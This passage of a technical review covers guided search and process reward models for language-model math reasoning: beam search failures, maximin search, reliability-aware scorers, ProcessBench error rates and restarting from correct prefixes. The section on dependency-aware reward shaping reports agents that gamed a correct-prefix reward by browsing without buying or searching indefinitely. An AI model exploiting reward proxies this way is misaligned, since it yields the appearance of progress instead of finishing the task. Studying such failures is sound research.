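| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, level left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, level left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

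The deficit at 32 solutions was larger on hard problems than on easy ones, and larger still when the training data contained no problems of that level. Search is supposed to help most on hard problems because few attempts at them succeed. Having so few good candidates also makes the scorer more likely to discard all of them.

Counting only finished solutions leaves out much of the computation that search uses. To finish one solution, the search generates eight candidates for every step, which is about as much text as eight independent attempts. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), a follow-up study with Mistral 7B on GSM8K, reports 75.4% coverage for a search that finishes one solution and 84.7% for eight independent attempts. Repeated sampling therefore had higher coverage for roughly the same amount of text, even when the search finished only one solution.

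However, high coverage is useful only if someone can recognise the correct solution among several, which is realistic for code with a complete test suite or for a formal proof. A user who needs one answer and cannot check it does benefit from the early lead of guided search. Varied solutions also tend to raise coverage, but the solutions a beam search finishes with often share their early steps.

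Yu and colleagues examined why OVM-guided search failed when it kept eight partial solutions out of 64 candidates. They continued each candidate several times and called it valid if any continuation reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failures, depending on the model and problem set, the pool contained valid candidates but the search discarded them all. In the rest, the policy generated no valid candidates at some step.

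This definition is generous, like Math-Shepherd's hard labels, so it makes selection look somewhat worse than it is. With the 16 continuations used on MATH, a partial solution with a value of only 0.05 counts as valid 56% of the time, so a value model that ranks it low has not necessarily made a mistake.

A test of the first step gives stronger evidence against the scorers. As the researchers increased the pool to 256 candidates, more problems had at least one valid candidate. But the searches kept a valid one only slightly more often, no more often, or less often. Independent errors of equal size would not make the searches keep a valid candidate less often, because the share of valid candidates stays about the same as the pool grows. The scorers probably gave some of their highest scores to poor candidates.

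### Results with other scorers and search methods

The scaling-flaws study used language models from 2023 and early 2024, and its authors did not test whether larger scorers or more training data would help. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, used a somewhat newer pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the process reward model released for it. In October 2025 they reported average accuracy on 23 sets of mathematics problems:

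| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7 |
| Beam search, 4 kept and 6 next steps each | 71.9 |
| Majority vote among 8 answers | 71.4 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 |
| At least one of 8 answers correct | 79.8 |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did not differ significantly from best-of-8 in accuracy, but they generated much more text. The policy wrote a correct answer to 79.8% of the problems within eight attempts, so better selection among finished answers could have raised accuracy by up to seven points without any search. A search that keeps one partial solution was no more accurate with 20 candidates per step (71.2%) than with six (71.6%).

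Cinquin and colleagues blame unreliable scores in the middle of solutions. The correlation between a score and the correctness of the finished answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since even an exact value model cannot predict outcomes that are not yet determined. Their tree search result still fits the explanation, because the search used only the scores of finished solutions and ranked as well as any other search method.

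How a search allocates its computation also affects its accuracy. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that a Monte Carlo tree search modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, became less accurate beyond a moderate compute budget on GSM8K and the Game of 24. With the same policy and value model, changing how the search selects steps made accuracy improve steadily again as the budget grew. In tests of language-model agents, *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) found that unguided tree search did worse than parallel sampling. Adding step values helped greatly, but with fixed values the agent tended to keep extending a promising path without exploring others.

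Some guided searches beat simpler methods. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on a large collection of long answers and used it to guide DeepSeek models of up to 14 billion parameters. The search selects among blocks of text instead of single steps, and it used computation more efficiently than best-of-N or majority voting. The paper warns that the value model will need retraining for newer policies. Zhoubian and colleagues, who match each value model to its policy, report that their tree search outperformed best-of-N with a process reward model on coding problems.

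Training the scorer better can also help. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) ran a beam search with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, keeping four partial solutions and generating up to 12 next steps for each. At the largest setting, a four-billion-parameter scorer trained on both step labels and outcomes beat an OVM by 4.9% on MATH500 and on a set of Chinese exam problems. This comparison was between scorers, so it does not show whether either search would beat repeated sampling.

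### Wider beams and less reliance on scores

The simplest protection against a wrong ranking is to keep more partial solutions. In the example with one good candidate and 99 poor ones, the good one has the highest score 32% of the time but is among the top four 58% of the time. Yu and colleagues also found that wider beams kept a valid first step more often. Even at a width of 16, the result was well below what a perfect scorer would have achieved.

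A search must keep at least one good partial solution at every selection step. If the chance of losing the last one is 5% at each step, the chance of still having one after 20 steps is only 36%. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves a lower bound on this cumulative risk of failure. It also shows that a wider beam reduces the risk, because more poor candidates must receive inflated scores at the same time, but does not remove it. The proof assumes that the errors are independent, but near-copies of one flawed solution will probably share the same error, so a wide beam can fill up with them.

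Another approach is to choose candidates at random, with probabilities that rise with their scores, rather than always keeping the highest-scoring ones. When Yu and colleagues did this, the share of selections that kept at least one valid candidate rose by about two points on GSM8K, up to six on MATH, and up to 12 on problem levels missing from the training data.

The setting that worked best on MATH barely used the scores. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a candidate scoring 1 was only 1.1 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0. Nearly random selection does well on this measure because it keeps a varied set. If eight of 64 candidates are valid, a random choice of eight includes at least one valid candidate 68% of the time. But a search that selected this way would lose most of its early advantage, and the researchers measured only the selections, not the accuracy of complete searches.

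Their follow-up study makes the randomness depend on the value model's uncertainty. The model has ten slightly different last layers, trained to agree where there is plenty of similar training data. For each place in the beam, the program mixes these layers at random and keeps the candidate that scores highest under that mixture. A candidate with an uncertain score therefore sometimes wins a place. The table shows coverage on GSM8K, in percent:

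| Finished solutions | 1 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9 | 84.7 | 90.8 |
| Ordinary value-guided search | 75.4 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Uncertainty-aware search | 67.8 | 87.5 | 90.5 |

With 16 solutions, the method scored 4.7 points higher than ordinary guidance but only matched repeated sampling, which generates far less text. With one solution, it scored 7.6 points lower than ordinary guidance. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty differently in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, by scoring the same text several times with random parts of the network switched off. They also find that process reward models are unreliable on reasoning unlike their training data.

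Beam search could also recover from some errors if it could go back. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the value estimates are correct but always one token late. All candidates for the next token then have the same score, so the estimates can't guide the choice. They show whether it was good only after one more token. Their method, VGB, moves randomly through the tree of partial texts and sometimes deletes the last token, using the estimates to set the probability of each move. They prove that, for a broad class of value errors, its accuracy does not fall as texts get longer.

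VGB outperformed simpler methods at writing test cases for Python programs and balanced sequences of brackets. Partial answers to these tasks are much easier to check than partial mathematical arguments. VGB is also designed to sample answers in proportion to a reward rather than find the single best one, so its guarantee doesn't directly imply higher accuracy on mathematics.

### Maximin search

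Joo and Klabjan's remedy, published in August 2026, deals with errors that similar partial solutions share. Maximin search assumes that the scorer's errors vary smoothly, so two partial solutions with similar internal representations have similar errors. It then keeps the set with the best worst-case total value:

total score − B × √(sum of similarities over all pairs)

B is the assumed size of the errors, and similarity runs from 0 for unrelated partial solutions to 1 for identical ones. The sum includes each pair in both orders and each partial solution paired with itself. The sum is 4 for two identical solutions, which gives a penalty of 2B, and 2 for two unrelated ones, which gives a penalty of 1.41B.

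Suppose B is 0.2 and the search can keep two of three candidates. Two near-copies score 0.90 and 0.88, and an unrelated solution scores 0.80. Ordinary beam search keeps the near-copies. Maximin search scores that pair at 1.78 − 0.40 = 1.38 and scores the first candidate plus the unrelated one at 1.70 − 0.28 = 1.42, so it keeps the second pair. That pair still contains a usable solution if the near-copies' scores are too high.

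Joo and Klabjan used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini as policies, with a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model and budgets of 16 and 64 candidates. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, in percent:

| Policy and budget | Best-of-N | Ordinary guided beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen, 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi, 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
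| Phi, 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

The paper reports average improvements of 17–35% over ordinary guided search, but these are relative figures, and the AIME results inflate them. On AIME 2024, a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as an 88% improvement, although the test has only 30 problems. Across all 16 combinations of policy, budget and problem set, maximin search gained an average of 2.1 percentage points over ordinary guided search and 1.4 over best-of-N. It needed no new training, and choosing the set added less than 1% to the running time.

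The method can't help a search that keeps only one partial solution, because the penalty is then the same for every candidate. The method also depends on B. When the true errors are unknown, Joo and Klabjan estimate B from how much the scores vary within a solution, which would largely miss errors that are consistent. Keeping a varied set improves the odds that a good candidate survives, but maximin search will still discard every good candidate if their scores are all low enough.

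They also tested the method by adding random noise to the scores on 100 problems. With a standard deviation of 1, ordinary guided search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. But the noise was independent for each score, so this test gives little evidence about how the method handles the shared errors it is designed for.

### Scores that include their own reliability

A scorer could instead indicate which of its estimates to trust. BetaPRM, the model in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (May 2026), outputs an estimated probability of success μ and a concentration κ, which describes how certain that estimate is. Together they define a range of plausible values with standard deviation

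σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

When μ is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.24 if κ is 3 and 0.05 if κ is 95, but an ordinary scorer would output 0.6 in both cases.

Training uses the number of successes among 16 continuations of each partial solution. An ordinary model learns to match the observed fraction, such as 10/16, as if it were exact. BetaPRM instead learns to assign a high probability to the observed count. Its loss is large if it makes a confident prediction and the count is very different. A low κ indicates less confidence and allows for a wider range of counts.

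The researchers used BetaPRM to choose among 16 finished solutions to mathematics problems with images, and lowered the scores of solutions with many uncertain steps. Across four base models, the average gain over an ordinary process reward model ranged from 1.3 to 3.4 points. The two methods differed both in how the estimate was trained and in how its reliability was used, so the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

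They also used the reliability estimates to decide how much to generate. The program generates solutions in batches and stops when the leading solution's cautious score is above every rival's optimistic score. Otherwise, it cuts off the strongest rival at a weak or uncertain step and has the policy continue from there. Compared with always generating 16 solutions, this used 17–34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

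The gain depended on stopping early. Without it, the program was less accurate than ordinary best-of-16 on three of the four problem sets and no more accurate on the fourth. The researchers suggest that the extra candidates misled an imperfect scorer, as we would expect from selection bias.

They did not try BetaPRM in a beam search, where it would guide many more selections among less complete solutions. Its reliability estimates also come from training data and can be wrong. A search that prefers high scores with high reliability will tend to select partial solutions for which both estimates are too high.

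## Mistakes left undetected in promising partial solutions

Suppose a search compares two partial solutions to the same problem. The first contains an early mistake that the value model did not detect, so it scores 0.8, although a single continuation from it has only a 2% chance of succeeding. The second is sound and scores 0.7, and a single continuation from it has a 60% chance of succeeding. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring solution will keep the first and discard the second.

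Writing more continuations of the flawed solution helps little. The table shows what happens when the policy writes eight continuations in total and divides them in different ways:

| Source of the eight continuations | At least one is correct | A vote picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| All from the flawed solution | 15% | Almost never |
| Four from each | 98% | 11% |
| All from the sound solution | 99.9% | 99% |

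The last column assumes that continuations which keep the mistake all reach the same wrong answer, that failed continuations of the sound solution each reach a different wrong answer, and that ties are broken at random. The first assumption is often realistic. If the shared text has x = 2 where it should have x = 3, correct algebra leads to the same wrong number every time. Seven or eight answers then match because they started from the same error, though their agreement looks like strong confirmation.

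When a mistaken partial solution and a sound one are each continued four times, the mistaken answer usually gets four votes, while the sound solution leads to only two or three correct answers on average. The right answer therefore almost always appears but usually loses the vote. Keeping the sound solution is most useful when a test suite, or some other method besides voting, can identify the right answer. Voting works better among attempts that start from the original problem, because they don't necessarily share the mistake, although a policy prone to that mistake may still repeat it in most of them.

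### When a high score is wrong, and when it is right

In this example the value model has missed a fatal error, as a PPO critic did in the TPPO study, so its score is a bad estimate. Sampling continuations would reveal this, because nearly all of them would fail.

A high score can also be accurate for a partial solution that contains a mistake, if the policy usually corrects the mistake later. A process reward model that marks the step as wrong and a value model that outputs 0.8 are then both right, and if the goal of the search is only to find the correct answer, there is no reason to discard the partial solution.

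A wrong argument can lead directly to the right answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. If the reward depends only on the final answer, this partial solution has a value close to 1, and sampling more continuations will not reveal the mistake. The value model predicts the reward accurately, but the reward does not measure the quality of the reasoning, so training labels derived from it mark the invalid step as good.

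### How often right answers contain wrong steps

To measure how well models find mistakes in reasoning, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions from twelve open language models. Experts with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the first wrong step in each solution or declared the whole solution correct. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step rose steeply with difficulty:

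| Problem set | Level | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, so current models may have different rates. The experts also counted missing conditions and justifications as errors, though these omissions don't necessarily make the final answer wrong. About 30% of solutions were excluded, mostly because too few experts agreed. Even among the remaining flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the first three experts agreed only 48% of the time. But the increase with difficulty appeared for every model that Zheng and colleagues tested, so one unusually error-prone model is unlikely to explain it.

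Many of the first errors came within the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH, and within the first six on the two harder sets. In a step-level search, every later selection may build on such an early mistake.

In the benchmark, a model must either identify the first wrong step in a solution or accept the whole solution. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy at finding the exact first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at accepting sound ones, so it is low if either accuracy is low. A model that accepts 95% of sound solutions but locates only 4% of first errors scores 7.7, though it would look reliable if tested only on sound solutions.

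### What Monte Carlo labels teach

Many process reward models learn from the kind of labels *Math-Shepherd* introduced, where a step counts as correct if any of several continuations reaches the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team tested these labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labeled 860,000 solutions using eight continuations per step. They also had a 72-billion-parameter language model judge the steps of the same solutions directly, and trained a seven-billion-parameter process reward model on each set of labels. For comparison, they trained one more model on the original *Math-Shepherd* labels and another on PRM800K, a collection of human judgements.

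| Labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in their labels. Direct judgement raised F1 from 40.1 to 46.5. The human labels gave the best result from the smallest dataset, but they covered different solutions, so label quality may not explain the whole difference.

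Monte Carlo labeling marks a correct step in a hard problem as bad if all eight continuations happen to fail, and marks a wrong step as good if the policy recovers in even one of them. *SCAN* also reports that models used for this kind of annotation both underestimate and overestimate correctness.

The results on Omni-MATH fit this explanation. The model trained on the new Monte Carlo labels accepted only 54% of fully correct solutions, while the model trained on the judge's labels accepted 95%. It also located fewer of the real mistakes (12% against 22%), so excessive caution does not account for all its errors. On the easy GSM8K problems, where sound steps seldom have low values, the Monte Carlo labels gave the better F1 (74.0 against 60.9).

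In *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, Sun, Li and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of value-based process verifiers to the small number of continuations behind each label. More continuations, or less noisy estimates from the same number, would help a model predict value, but a high value would still not mean that the steps so far are correct.

Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more of the eight continuations to succeed before calling a step correct, but results got worse on both tests. A higher threshold rejects more recoverable mistakes, but also more sound steps in difficult problems.

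Mistakes were especially hard to find in solutions that reached the right answer. ProcessBench contains 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. The model trained on *Math-Shepherd* data located the first error in 1.2% of them, and the model trained on human labels in 28.2%. The 1.2% rate is about what one would expect from a model that has learned to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer, since all of these did.

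The new Monte Carlo labels come first in the best-of-8 column because that test rewards only correct final answers, so a model isn't penalized for giving a high score to a wrong argument that reaches the right answer. The four models differ little, and none beat a simple majority vote, which reached 66.2%. The test also multiplied the scores of all steps, which suits independent judgements of correctness but not value estimates, because each value estimate already predicts the outcome of the whole solution. When the researchers used only the last step's score, the models trained on Monte Carlo labels chose better answers.

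### Combining two kinds of label

Zhang and colleagues improved the training data by keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A model trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The judge is likely to disagree with the Monte Carlo labels when later continuations happened to repair a wrong step, or when the policy could not finish the solution from a sound step, so the filter removes many of these cases. It cannot remove errors that the judge misses if continuations from them still reach the correct answer.

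The team trained its released models on a larger collection filtered the same way. The seven-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 73.5 and the 72-billion-parameter version 78.3. On the 259 solutions with right answers but wrong steps, the smaller model located 56% of the first errors. It also reached 67.6% in the best-of-8 test, so better error detection did not make it worse at choosing answers.

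A general language model that reasons before it judges can do even better. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, scored 87.9 on the same benchmark, although writing out a critique takes far more computation than producing a score with a small network. Newer work still needs judgements of individual steps. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reported that its scorer, which learns from both step labels and outcomes, beat one trained on step labels alone by 9.2%. Qwen's 2025 model, which was trained on much more step-level data, had the best overall result. A scorer trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very poorly.

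### Learning to locate the first error from outcomes

Step labels are expensive, so Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, tried to learn the location of the first error from final answers alone. They assume that a solution fails if it contains an error and succeeds if it does not. For each partial solution along the way, their network outputs the probability p that an error has already occurred. The method combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

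predicted probability of failure = Σ w(t) p(t), where w(t) = e^(p(t)/α) / Σ e^(p(j)/α)

The weights favour the partial solutions that look most likely to contain an error, and α controls how strongly. Suppose the predicted probabilities of an error after each of four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. With α = 0.2, the combined prediction is 0.89. A plain average would be 0.5, which would wrongly penalise the network for predicting a low probability of error after the first two steps, which are sound.

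When Jia and colleagues tried taking the maximum, the network made a meaningful prediction only at the end of the solution and gave every earlier partial solution the same trivial value. The last partial solution contains all the text, so the network can predict the outcome from it without learning where the mistake occurred. The weighted sum always gives the earlier positions some weight, and the method using it located errors better than previous models trained only on outcomes.

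The paper proves that, for a small enough α, only the true error labels minimise the expected loss. The proof also assumes that an error-free partial solution occurs at most M times as often in failed solutions as in successful ones. If the partial solution has value V under the policy that generated the data, this ratio is (1 − V)/V, so V must be at least 1/(1 + M). The assumption therefore excludes error-free partial solutions that the policy can almost never complete correctly. Their outcomes look the same as those that follow a fatal mistake.

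The assumption about final answers is a bigger problem. In ProcessBench, over half of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct final answers contain a wrong step, yet the training label for such a solution marks every step as sound. The main analysis also excludes solutions that correct themselves, though the paper describes a way to extend the method to them. Learning where outcomes usually go wrong does not require step labels, but it cannot detect an invalid argument that reliably leads to a rewarded answer.

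### Restarting from the last correct step

If the first error comes late enough, the text before it may be worth keeping. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 failed attempts from reinforcement learning and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. The correct beginning averaged 34% of the steps.

The researchers also tested restarts on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The policy made 32 full attempts at each problem. They then cut off each failed attempt before its first error and sampled 32 continuations from each correct beginning. On eight problems, all 32 full attempts had failed, but at least one restart succeeded.

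The comparison does not use equal numbers of samples. A problem with 32 failures can have up to 32 correct beginnings, and so up to 1,024 continuations, or about 900 if 88% of the failures provide a usable beginning. If the policy solves a problem once in 200 fresh attempts on average, it has an 85% chance of failing all 32 attempts and a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in another 900 fresh attempts. The result shows that many failures contain a beginning from which success is possible. A fair test of whether restarting is better would give both methods the same number of samples or the same amount of generated text.

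Liu and colleagues use the same idea for credit assignment. In their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), a process reward model locates the first error in each failed answer. Tokens before the error receive a partial reward α, and the rest receive none. The method then subtracts the group's average. This gives a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails, whereas GRPO gives none. For example, if α is 0.5 and the correct beginning makes up 34% of each failed answer, the average is 0.17, so tokens before the error get an advantage of +0.33 and the rest get −0.17.

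VPPO improved both single-attempt accuracy and the chance of at least one success in several attempts. It needs only the location of the first error instead of a numerical reward for every step, and a benchmark can directly test how well a detector finds that location. However, if the detector placed the error too late, VPPO would reward the mistake. Even with an accurate detector, VPPO rewards correctness, not progress, so a beginning of true but useless statements gets as much credit per token as one that nearly solves the problem.

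### When correct beginnings become the goal

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) shows how badly this can go. Before developing their main method, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained agents by using a language model to find the first wrong turn in each failed episode and giving credit to the turns before it.

| Task | Change from the baseline method | What happened |
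|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Success up 3.2 points | Correct beginnings matched real progress |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Task score down 42 points | Agents earned credit for browsing without buying |
| Search-R1 (answering questions by search) | Success fell to 0% | 96% of attempts never gave an answer |

In the search task, looking up another document was rarely a mistake and earned credit even when the episode failed, while giving an answer did not. The policy could therefore collect reward by searching indefinitely. Household tasks were less vulnerable because their steps follow a fixed order, such as finding an object, picking it up and delivering it, so correct early steps usually bring the agent closer to the goal.

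These early experiments differed from the study's main protocol and gave more credit to earlier turns than VPPO does. They do not contradict VPPO's results in mathematics, but they show that a correct beginning is a poor proxy for value when the policy can keep taking safe actions without finishing.

The main method in the study, DARS, gives credit for completed requirements instead of for position. If an agent shopping for lotion picks body wash, the credit for choosing the right size and scent shrinks, since those choices belong to the wrong product. Credit for staying within the price limit remains. If the agent goes back to lotion, the lost credit returns. In one comparison on ALFWorld, the success rate was 94.3% with a moderate reduction after an error, 90.2% with no reduction, and 84.2% with all dependent credit removed. The full penalty probably did worst because work done after a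 mistake still carried some useful information, or because the penalty let the annotator's own errors do too much damage.

Trained with this more careful credit alone, the search agent did not learn to answer. It eventually made three searches on every question and got none right. Adding a separate reward for committing to an answer raised accuracy to 41.6%, compared with 39.5% for the baseline. With only the answering reward, the agent stopped searching and accuracy was 24.6%.

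### Testing a partial solution before committing to it

Sampling a few continuations before discarding an alternative can reduce the harm from a missed fatal error in a search. Hariri and colleagues describe this as an option when learned values are unreliable. With four continuations from each partial solution in the opening example, the sound one has more successes 96% of the time, the two tie in nearly 4% of cases, and the flawed one has more about once in 400. Running a full test at every step would take a lot of computation, so it makes most sense for choices that the search cannot undo.

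The test is much weaker when the values are close. If they are 0.6 and 0.5 and four continuations are sampled from each partial solution, the better one scores higher 48% of the time, the worse one scores higher 26% of the time, and they tie otherwise. But choosing the worse one lowers the chance of success by only 0.1, so sampling works best against the mistakes that do the most damage. It does not detect an invalid argument that reaches the right answer.

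Keeping alternatives also helps, as the even split in the example showed, but only if some of them branch off before the mistake.

A search that detects a failure can also go back, but going back one step at a time may take very long if the cause lies much earlier. Suppose the mistake is in step 2, the search detects the failure at step 10, and each step has three options. The search may have to try all 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations of steps 3 to 10 before it returns to step 2. To return there directly, it has to identify the decision that caused the failure.

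### What an exact checker permits

Discarding a partial solution is completely safe only if no continuation of it can succeed. Hariri and colleagues call a check "sound for rejection" if it rejects only such partial solutions. In Sudoku, two fives in the same row justify rejection, because the player may not change them later. A low value doesn't justify rejection in this sense, because even an exact value of 0.02 means that one continuation in fifty succeeds.

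In ordinary written reasoning, proving that a step is false does not prove that every continuation will fail, because the model can write that the step was wrong, correct it and continue. Rejecting a partial solution because of a false step is sound only if earlier decisions remain binding or a rule forbids the solution from withdrawing them.

In *CORE*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a search method for problems where such checks exist. The language model proposes one decision at a time, and a checker returns one of three results: pass, fail or unknown. When a check fails, the checker also returns a conflict core, a set of earlier decisions that cannot all appear in any valid solution. The search jumps back to the most recent decision in this set and changes it. It also stores the set and skips any later candidate that contains all of those decisions.

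Their example uses the Game of 24 with the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6. The model first adds 1 and 3, leaving 4, 4 and 6. It then adds 4 and 6, and finally the other 4, to get 14. An exhaustive calculation shows that no operations on 4, 4 and 6 give 24, so the first addition alone rules out a solution and is the conflict core. The search returns to the first step without trying other second steps, and can then find 6 / (1 − 3/4) = 24.

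The unknown result keeps the search from treating a suspected mistake as proven. For instance, if a half-written program fails a test, the checker returns unknown because the rest of the program may fix the failure. The search can continue from that program, but it is not allowed to store a conflict.

Song and colleagues prove that the search never discards a valid solution and finds one if it exists, provided that several conditions hold. Every stored conflict must be sound, the final checker must be exact, and the number of options and steps must be finite. The checker must also never reject the beginning of a valid solution, the model must eventually propose every legal option, and the search must have no budget limit. The experiments with language models used four candidates per decision and at most 32 calls to the checker, so the search could still fail to find a solution even if it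 never wrongly ruled one out.

The researchers tested the search on 2,000 graph-coloring problems, where neighboring points must have different colors. To isolate the benefit of jumping back, they gave every method the same proposals and the same exact checker. With 30 points, going back one step at a time took a median of 223.5 checks, jumping back took 147, and jumping back with stored conflicts took 134.5. With 18 points, jumping back helped little because most searches rarely had to go back.

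With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CORE solved an average of 75.9% of problems across five tasks, using 10.9 checks per problem. Tree of Thoughts, a search over several lines of reasoning, solved 72.5% with 18.6 checks. The largest gain, from 67% to 73%, was on a block-stacking task where a program can verify every move. The gain was only 1.8 points on the GSM8K word problems, where the checker can verify arithmetic but returns "unknown" for much of the reasoning in words.

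A learned score could suggest which decisions to reconsider. The researchers tested suggestions of this kind that influenced the search without permanently excluding anything, and average success was 74.9%, with 14.3 checks per problem. Treating a learned score as proof would be riskier, because a single false conflict would exclude every valid solution that contains the same decisions. False alarms can be common. On Omni-MATH, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter process reward model flagged an error in 21% of the fully correct solutions and failed to locate the first real error in 35% of the flawed ones.
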